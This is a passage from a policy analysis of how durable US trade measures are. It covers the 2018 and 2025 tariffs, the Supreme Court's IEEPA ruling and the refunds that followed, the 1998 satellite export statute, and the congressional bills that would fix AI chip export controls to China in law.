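Exporters may have stayed more cautious than newspaper coverage suggests. Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trade war and peace* that some risk of a return to the 1930 rates survived until 2018. Members of Congress kept proposing to end China's permanent status, and since the Second World War the United States has moved more than twenty countries to the higher rates or an embargo, including Russia in 2022. When Trump imposed a different set of tariffs on China in 2018, imports of the goods most exposed to the 1930 rates grew relative to others by about as much as they had around 2001, probably because the new tariffs made a return to the 1930 rates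 seem unlikely. This evidence suggests that the 2000 statute greatly reduced doubt about tariff rates but did not end it.

The same study estimates how long firms expected the 2018 tariffs to last. Trump had promised tariffs on China during the 2016 campaign, but trade data show no sign that firms prepared for them. Once the tariffs arrived, firms put the chance that they would end in any given year above 70%, which implies an expected life of less than a year and a half. By 2023 firms put that chance at 21%, which implies nearly five years. The main change over that period was that President Biden kept the tariffs, although he could have removed them.

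These beliefs were inferred from a model of trade flows, without surveying firms. But the pattern suggests that a measure becomes credible when a president from the other party keeps it. The 2022 chip controls went through a similar change of party in January 2025. Trump kept most of them, which should have made them more credible, but then allowed sales of certain chips to resume, which probably undid some of that gain.

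### The emergency duties of 2025

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency block or regulate trade with foreign countries. Donald Trump was the first president to use it to impose tariffs. In February 2025 he put a 10% duty on most Chinese goods, citing drug trafficking, and doubled it a month later. In April he added a "reciprocal" tariff of at least 10% on all countries, citing trade deficits. The reciprocal rate for China started at 34%, rose to 84% in less than a week, and reached 125% the next day.

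An importer who ordered Chinese goods in March, when the emergency duties were 20%, faced duties of 145% by mid-April. Trump later suspended much of the increase, extended the suspension under the truce with China, and exempted beef, coffee, fruit and other goods.

Businesses and states sued, and the lower courts ruled against the tariffs. The courts paused their rulings, which kept the duties in force until the Supreme Court decided the case (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, six of the nine justices held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them.

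The administration rebuilt the tariffs within days, on other laws.

| Legal basis | In force | Duty | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers (IEEPA) | February 2025 to February 2026 | Up to 145% on most Chinese goods, at least 10% on other countries' | The Supreme Court |
| Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 | 24 February to 24 July 2026 | 10% on imports worldwide | The law's 150-day limit |
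| Section 301 of the same Act | Since 24 July 2026 | 10% or 12.5% on goods from 60 trading partners | No end date |

Trump issued the first new orders on the day of the ruling (Wiley, *Trump Imposes Section 122 Tariffs After Halting IEEPA Tariffs*, 2026). The July duties started the minute the temporary ones expired (Holland & Knight, *And the (Tariff) Beat Goes On*, 2026). Section 301 allows duties against unfair foreign practices after an investigation, and officials found that the 60 partners, which supply about 99.4% of American imports, had not properly banned imports made with forced labour. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Administration Rebuilds Global Tariff Program Under Section 301* (2026), the result keeps much of the earlier programme's economic effect on a different legal basis.

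Section 301 gives the new tariffs a firmer basis. Nurmamat (2026), in *China braces as new US global tariffs loom*, called them "more durable" before they began. Baker Donelson's *Forced Labor Section 301 Tariffs Imposed to Replace Expiring Section 122 Tariffs* (2026) says they will stay until officials amend them. Officials can do so at any time. The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that in late November, a week after the summit, the administration proposed raising duties on 14 economies, including China, by 15 to 20%. Importers can now be fairly sure they will pay some tariff, but they don't know how much.

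The ruling did not affect the 25% tariff on Nvidia's H200, which rests on a 1962 trade law. The Court distinguished the two statutes because the 1962 law expressly mentions duties and IEEPA does not. The Court also noted that if "regulate" included taxing, IEEPA would allow taxes on exports, which the Constitution forbids. This reasoning strengthens the case against charging exporters a share of their revenue. A president could still use IEEPA to ban chip exports in an emergency, because the Act lists prohibiting exports among the powers it grants.

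### Refunds and the importers who had adapted

The government owes importers $166 billion in refunds for the emergency duties. In March 2026 Judge Richard Eaton of the Court of International Trade ruled that everyone who had paid was entitled to a refund, whether or not they had sued. *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg 2026) reports that customs had returned more than $115 billion by August and that the administration wants to pay only those who sued. The court has since allowed a class action on behalf of more than 330,000 importers. Refunds go out quickly once officials approve them. In the third phase, officials cleared nearly 16 million more imports in just over two weeks, according to Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase*.

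Refunds help the importers who did not adapt to the duties. Suppose one importer keeps its Chinese supplier and pays 100 in duty, while another spends 60 on moving to a supplier elsewhere. Before the ruling, the second importer is 40 better off. After it, the first gets its 100 back with interest and the second gets nothing, which leaves the second 60 worse off. The second may still gain if the new supplier turns out cheaper or if later duties fall harder on China. But anyone who watched this happen has less reason to adapt quickly next time.

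A chip exporter can't expect the same treatment. A court can order the government to refund a tariff because the amount paid is on record, but a control on sales creates no such record.

### What firms did while they waited

Importers' most visible response was to buy early. In the 1990s, imports from China rose in the months before each yearly renewal decision and fell after the renewal. Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian found that the swing equaled 62% of the possible tariff increase, so imports of a product facing a possible 30-percentage-point increase would swing by nearly 19%. Importers again rushed goods in during the first months of 2025, and imports fell sharply in April. A 2019 version of *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* adds that trade can look healthy before a feared change and then fall steeply even if the change never comes, because buyers are using up their stocks.

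Chinese companies also bought H20 chips ahead of possible controls in early 2025. Chips suit early buying better than most goods in one way, because buyers can use them immediately instead of storing them. But chips age fast, and money spent on this year's chip is not available for next year's. A fall in chip sales after a control takes effect can therefore come partly from early buying, which makes it weaker evidence of the control's effect than it seems.

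Buyers delay orders when they expect prices to fall. *Trade war and peace* cites earlier research that found American importers ran down their stocks before the North American Free Trade Agreement cut tariffs in the 1990s. The nearest parallel in chips is that demand on China's grey market apparently fell when Washington reopened H20 sales in July 2025.

Moving to other suppliers takes longer. For each percentage point of extra tariff in 2018 and 2019, American imports of the affected Chinese goods soon fell by about 2.5%, and from 2021 they fell by a further 1.8%. The later fall came partly from slow adjustment and partly from firms no longer expecting the tariffs to end. Chinese chip buyers have similarly moved towards domestic processors and computing power rented abroad, partly under pressure from Beijing.

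The amount of investment that the 2025 tariffs delayed is harder to measure. In a thought experiment, Handley and Limão supposed that the United States threatened all its trading partners as it had threatened China before 2002, but raised no tariffs. Even a moderate chance of a policy change cut the number of foreign firms entering the American market by about 40%. Whole-economy investment figures for 2025 and 2026 can't confirm or refute such an effect, because spending on AI data centres grew so fast that it could have hidden a fall elsewhere. The administration also exempted most computers and chips from the reciprocal tariffs in April 2025, so the fastest-growing investment was among the best protected from them.

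### From tariffs to chip licences

A refused licence stops a sale, whereas a tariff only raises the price. In Handley and Limão's formula, the share of profit at risk is about half in their average industry and approaches 100% as the threatened tariff rises without limit. For the example firm that can enter for 100, a 13% yearly chance of a permanent ban makes entry worth about 69, compared with 95 for the same chance of a high tariff. Even with a 3.2% chance of a ban, entry is worth only 102, barely more than it costs. Chip exporters should therefore respond more strongly than the toy makers of the 1990s to the same amount of policy uncertainty.

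Firms' incentives also differ. Permanent low tariffs rewarded companies that relied on the government's promise, which many of them had lobbied Congress to make. Chip exporters mostly want a control to end, so Handley and Limão's export figure is a poor guide to how much more firms would comply if a control became permanent. The figure is more useful for permissions, where the firm wants the government to keep its word.

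The closest match is the position of Samsung and SK Hynix in China, where yearly licences replaced their standing permissions. This is nearly the reverse of the 2000 statute, which ended the yearly vote on China's low tariff rates. Congress never withdrew those rates, but the yearly vote still kept firms out of the US market. The tariff evidence therefore predicts less investment in new production lines even if BIS renews the licences every time. The two companies' 2026 upgrades don't contradict this, because Handley and Limão studied decisions more like building a new plant than upgrading an existing one.

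The tariff model also applies to China's own chipmakers, because a trade barrier protects domestic producers. In Handley and Limão's simulations, doubt about trade policy discourages domestic firms from entering once the current tariff is above roughly 10%, because they have more to lose if it is removed. An American ban on Nvidia's best chips protects Chinese chipmakers far more than a 10% tariff would, so they have more reason to hold back if Washington might lift the ban than if it were permanent. This weighs against the idea that erratic controls do the most to build up rivals, though Beijing's own subsidies and import limits weaken the effect.

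## Controls written into statute: satellites and the chip bills

Congress can fix a restriction in law as firmly as it fixed low tariffs for Chinese goods. In October 1998 it put commercial satellites on the United States Munitions List, the register of military goods whose export the State Department licenses, and barred the president from removing them. Congress did not pass a law restoring the president's authority to remove them until December 2012.

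### The satellite statute

The Commerce Department normally licenses exports of civilian goods that also have military uses, and it weighs trade against security. The State Department treats everything on its list as a weapon, including spare parts. In 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of commercial communications satellites from State to Commerce, as their manufacturers wanted.

In February of that year a Chinese Long March rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral had crashed just after lift-off, killing at least six people by China's official count. Insurers would not cover the next launch without an outside review, and engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American satellite maker, took part in one. Loral sent the findings to the Chinese rocket makers without a State Department licence. Because space rockets and long-range missiles share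 much of their technology, Defense Department analysts concluded that sharing the findings had harmed national security.

The affair became a scandal when the press reported it in 1998. Clinton had recently let Loral launch another satellite in China while prosecutors were still investigating the company, whose chairman was one of the Democratic Party's largest donors. A House committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, began an inquiry, and Congress changed the law before the committee finished. Loral later settled the case for $20 million, and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million.

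The statute largely did what Congress wanted, because Chinese rockets nearly stopped launching satellites with American parts. But it also required a State Department licence for sales to France or Canada. According to the industry figures critics quoted most, American companies' share of commercial satellite sales fell from about 73% in 1995 to about 25% in 2005. Other counts show smaller falls. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space advertised a satellite without controlled American parts, and China launched one in 2007.

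The law is only one possible reason for the fall. The figures start more than three years before it took effect, so some of the decline may have come earlier. Orders collapsed after the telecoms boom ended in 2000, the dollar was strong, and European manufacturers had become better competitors. Customers order only about twenty large communications satellites in a typical year, so four lost orders can move a country's share by twenty percentage points. The European alternative was also less independent than its maker, Thales Alenia, had claimed. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex paid $8 million to settle charges that it had exported controlled components without licences, and Thales Alenia gave up the product line. The statute probably reduced American companies' sales, but nobody can say how much of the 48-point fall it caused.

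The repair took so long because presidents could move other goods off the munitions list by regulation, but moving satellites needed a vote in both houses. Few members wanted to cast a vote that opponents could describe as helping Chinese missiles, and only a handful of companies stood to gain. In 2009 the House passed a bill to restore the president's choice, but the Senate never took it up. Congress then asked the State and Defense Departments to study the risk, and in April 2012 they reported that most communications satellites could safely leave the list. Congress put the change into the annual defence bill, and the new export rules took effect in November 2014, sixteen years after the original law. Congress kept the ban on satellite exports to China.

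### Congressional review of chip sales

*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) cites the satellite law as one precedent for the AI OVERWATCH Act. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill ten days after Trump cleared Nvidia's H200 for China. It would require BIS to send two committees a copy of each application to sell advanced chips to China, or to a few other adversaries, at least 30 days before approving it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Congress could then block the licence by joint resolution.

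Mast's bill borrows this procedure from the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Khawam reports that members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales since then but have never stopped a sale, because the president can veto the resolutions. Congress has had more influence through an informal custom, in which the State Department tells the committees about a sale some 20 to 40 days before the formal notice and usually holds the sale back while a senior member objects. But the custom depends on goodwill, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ignored such an objection to $8 billion of arms sales to Israel. Khawam doubts that an administration would extend the same courtesy over chips under a bill meant to restrain it.

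The committee made the bill stricter before approving it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. It added a flat ban, with no emergency waiver, on chips more powerful than the H200. Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April with senators from both parties. The Senate bill sets the limit at 21,000 units of total processing performance. The H200 scores about 15,800, so BIS could still license it. For chips that reach the market after 1 January 2026, the limit drops to 4,800, or less for small, densely packed chips, which should stop manufacturers from designing new products to fit just below the ban.

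Banks's bill left out the joint resolution, so Congress would get 30 days' notice but no fast way to act on it. BIS would have to certify, among other things, that the government had no information that the buyer had supported the Chinese military. Khawam notes that the Defense Department lists Tencent, which had permission to buy H200s, as a Chinese military company, so BIS could hardly certify this for Tencent. The bill would also cancel existing licences for these chips, the opposite of the contract sanctity Congress once promised exporters.

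The same bill would give some exporters a permission that is harder to withdraw. American cloud companies that met security standards could install chips in most countries without a licence, provided they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and passed yearly audits or attested that they complied. The November 2026 rule already exempts American companies from the new licence requirement in five countries, but BIS can withdraw that exemption at any time.

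By July the bill was milder. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes a version that "affirms" Trump's ban on the most advanced chips and extends it for 18 months. It lists certificates on American supply, existing end-use rules and remote access, but no separate one on support for the Chinese military. A news report that the senator's office reposted as *Tech* (2026) says negotiators had shortened the ban from two years.

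### The other bills

Four days before Trump cleared the H200, six senators from both parties introduced a bill to keep the earlier limits. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Commerce Department to deny every application to sell advanced data-centre chips to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Its limits are set just above the H20's performance. The H20 has a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes a second, and the limit is 4,100. Tom's Hardware reports that the H20 and AMD's MI308 would have been the best chips American companies could sell to China for 30 months.

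After those 30 months the ban would continue, but officials could change the definition of an advanced chip. The office of Senator Ricketts, the bill's lead sponsor, describes this as a power to update the limits "as it sees fit" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2025). The bill's text is a little stricter, requiring a majority vote of the interagency committee that manages the Entity List and a briefing to Congress 30 days ahead. As of June 2026, the bill had seen no action beyond referral to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket (*SAFE Chips Act of 2025*).

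The Chip Security Act deals with chips that have already left the country. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group that supports it, says exported AI chips would need a way to verify their location so that officials could detect smuggling. Representative Bill Huizenga's version, offered as an amendment to the House defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*), starts with a government study of which mechanisms would work. As in the earlier example of the smuggling broker, better detection can make up for some doubt about whether a control will last.

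The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), also from Banks, would have made exporters certify that American buyers had priority for advanced chips before any went to a country of concern. The Senate passed it as part of its defence bill on 9 October 2025, according to Mondaq. Negotiators dropped it from the final bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. BIS then put much of this protection for American buyers into its January 2026 rule on the H200, but it can remove the protection without asking Congress.

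The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control foreign companies' use of advanced chips over a network, as well as the export of the chips themselves. The House passed it by a wide margin in January 2026. BIS has since issued its November rule on remote access under its existing powers, and that rule depends on the export or transfer of a physical chip. Because the bill would give BIS power over the rental itself, providers would have a weaker argument that the bureau had exceeded its authority.

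### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Lawmakers put their strongest chip measures in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed.

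The package would ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that it would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for weaker advanced chips, but negotiators had not yet released the final text. If they kept the design of Banks's April bill, Congress could block a licence only by passing an ordinary law within the 30 days.

The package also includes a softer version of the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Faisal reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing an outright ban. The softer terms may not be enough to get the act passed soon, since Senator Gallego still thought in early December that it would probably slip to 2027.

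| Bill | What it would fix in law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | An 18-month ban on the strongest chips, and notice to Congress for others | In the agreed defence package |
| Chip Security Act | Location or stock checks on exported chips | In the agreed defence package |
| MATCH Act | Pressure on allies to match equipment controls within 150 days | In the package, but disputed |
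| Remote Access Security Act | BIS power over rented computing | Passed the House; the package has some remote-access language |
| SAFE Chips Act | Refusal of all advanced chip licences, with limits locked for 30 months | No recorded progress beyond committee referral |
| GAIN AI Act | Priority for American buyers | Dropped in 2025; BIS adopted part of it by rule |

*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Banking Committee on the day of Scott's endorsement that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that its smaller cloud customers abroad would have to install software that lets the US government audit where their chips are. The company may have wanted to shape the coming requirement or to show senators that it didn't need one. Either way, once Nvidia has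 paid for a tracking system, it will have some reason to want its competitors to pay for one too.

### What the elections change and what a veto still blocks

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Any chip bill that Congress has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills in the package, is the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee and therefore the likely next chair. A Democratic majority can also bring up resolutions such as S.J. Res. 112, which never got a floor vote under Republican control.

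The elections also affect the stage at which the GAIN AI Act failed. Republican negotiators removed it while reconciling the House and Senate versions, so no president had to veto it, and few people outside Washington noticed. From January, the White House will have to persuade negotiators from the other party or veto a bill in public.

A veto is still a high barrier because overriding it takes two thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Wide support in committee suggests that this is possible for chip controls, but members can vote for a bill more freely when they expect it to stall. Controls in the defence bill would be more likely to survive a veto. Congress overrode Trump's veto of a defence bill on 1 January 2021, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. A president would also find it awkward to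 veto an 18-month ban on chips that the administration already blocks from sale to China.

A president may choose not to enforce a statute. In 2024 Congress banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and it took effect in January 2025, but Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and repeatedly extended that order while negotiating a sale. A chip ban would be harder to ignore in one respect, because Nvidia would need BIS to issue a licence that the statute forbids. Buyers and lenders would also know that a later government could treat the sale as a crime.

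### How strictly each design binds

The four designs in these debates are fixed technical thresholds, a floor with an expiry date, notice to Congress before officials loosen a control, and guaranteed enforcement funding. Only the first three affect how long a control lasts. For a rough estimate of their effects, suppose that officials have a 30% chance each year of withdrawing an ordinary BIS rule, that advance notice to Congress deters a third of those withdrawals, and that Congress has a 3% chance each year of repealing a permanent threshold.

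| Design | Who can loosen it | Chance of lasting three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BIS rule | BIS, at once | 34% |
| Notice to Congress | BIS, after 30 days | 51% |
| 18-month floor, then an ordinary rule | Congress at first, then BIS | 59% |
| Permanent threshold in statute | Congress | 91% |

The percentages are invented, but the ranking would change only if notice deterred more withdrawals than seems likely. An 18-month floor gives much less certainty than a permanent law, and buyers will know from its end date when to try again. If the 18 months start when the president signs the defence bill in December 2026, the ban ends in June 2028, and Trump would have about seven months left in office to reopen Blackwell sales. The original two-year ban, which the bill's supporters would be giving up, would have left him only a few weeks.

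A permanent threshold lasts longest, but it becomes outdated as chips improve. Suppose the best Chinese chip scores 12,000 today and improves by 40% a year, while the best American chip scores 40,000 and improves by 50% a year. A fixed limit of 21,000 starts at just over half the American level. The best Chinese chip reaches the limit after 20 months and scores about 23,500 after two years. The law then stops Nvidia from selling China some chips that are weaker than China's own. By that point the best American chip scores 90,000, so the limit is less than a quarter of the American level, which makes the rule much stricter than the one Congress chose.

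Even then, the limit would still have some use. Khawam points out that Chinese factories cannot make enough advanced chips, so American chips would add to China's supply even if each was slightly weaker than a Chinese one. But the aim of the control would have changed from denying China better chips to denying it more chips, and Congress might have chosen a different number for that. Setting the limit as a share of the best American chip's performance would keep it from falling further behind American products, but it would also let stronger chips into China every year without anyone deciding to allow them.

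Banks's bill would require BIS to refuse a new chip that scored 5,000 but allow it to license the older H200, which scores 15,800. This makes sense as protection against chips designed to fit the rules, but as production of the H200 ends, the bill would in effect ban nearly everything.

A similar problem arose with desktop computers in 1999, when Apple's Power Mac G4 crossed a US export-control performance threshold meant for much larger systems. Apple therefore could not freely sell it in dozens of countries. A 1997 law required the president to give Congress 180 days' notice before raising the threshold for the most sensitive destinations, so even a correction that hardly anyone opposed took months.

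The introduced texts of the AI OVERWATCH and SAFE Chips Acts lack only one of the designs, guaranteed enforcement money. The defence bill couldn't easily supply it, because an authorisation act sets policy and Congress provides the money in separate spending laws. BIS can't raise its own funds from exporters, since ECRA forbids fees on licence applications. To guarantee the money, Congress would need to provide a sum that continues each year without a new vote. In the earlier example, evasion earned a broker 10 and a 15% chance of detection made the expected fine 15. If staff shortages cut that chance to 8%, the expected fine falls to 8 and evasion becomes profitable, even if everyone is certain that the control will last and that officials will punish every breach they find.

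### The case for leaving officials free

Export officials need to act faster than Congress can. When Nvidia slowed the links on its chips to get around the 2022 limits, BIS closed the gap a year later without needing a committee to agree on a technical definition. Licence decisions often rest on classified information about one buyer, which a statute can't anticipate. A president who can loosen a control also has something to offer in negotiations. The United States got Chinese rare earths flowing again partly by suspending the Affiliates Rule, which it could not have offered if Congress had written the rule into law.

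The risk of locking in a mistake matters even more to this argument. When Congress writes a limit into law, it acts on its judgement of a threat at one moment, and the limit can outlast that judgement because repeal takes so many votes. Khawam notes that the arms-sales law has lasted fifty years through very different circumstances, and thinks this is partly because it sets a procedure and leaves the decision open. It also lets a president quietly withdraw a sale that Congress dislikes, whereas a flat ban forces a confrontation. Khawam therefore prefers notice and review for the strongest chips too, without an emergency waiver.

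David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, endorsed a social media post that called the AI OVERWATCH Act an attack on presidential authority. This constitutional objection is weak because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control exports only under authority Congress has delegated to them.

Supporters of the bills can answer the practical objections by pointing out that the bills would limit only officials' power to loosen controls. Both the AI OVERWATCH and SAFE Chips texts cover a chip if BIS classifies it as advanced under its own regulations or if it exceeds the numerical limits in the statute. BIS could therefore add a new chip by changing its regulations, as it did in 2023 with Nvidia's redesigned chips, and could later remove it. But BIS could not remove a chip that exceeds the statutory limits, so officials would lose the power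 they used to reopen H200 sales.

The SAFE Chips Act handles additions to the controls less well than Banks's bill, because BIS would have to refuse every licence application for any chip it added. Officials who wanted to review sales case by case might then leave the chip uncontrolled. Under Banks's bill, BIS could license most added chips after notice to Congress.

Loosening may sometimes be urgent, but as Khawam argues in defending the bill's lack of a waiver, it's hard to think of an emergency that would require selling the best AI chips to China. A more serious drawback is that the president could no longer offer those chips in negotiations. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator who can't make a concession can sometimes get better terms, because the other side stops asking for it. Beijing has good reason to press for Blackwell chips as long as it thinks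 the president can supply them.

Writing controls into statute fails if the numbers in the law are wrong from the start or become wrong before Congress will change them. The current package limits that damage in two ways. Its 18-month ban would end far sooner than the satellite law did, and it would apply only to China and a few other adversaries, whereas the satellite law also covered sales to allies. Much of the business that American satellite makers said they had lost was in friendly countries. When Congress repaired that law, it let the president decide again how to control sales to those countries but kept the restriction on China.
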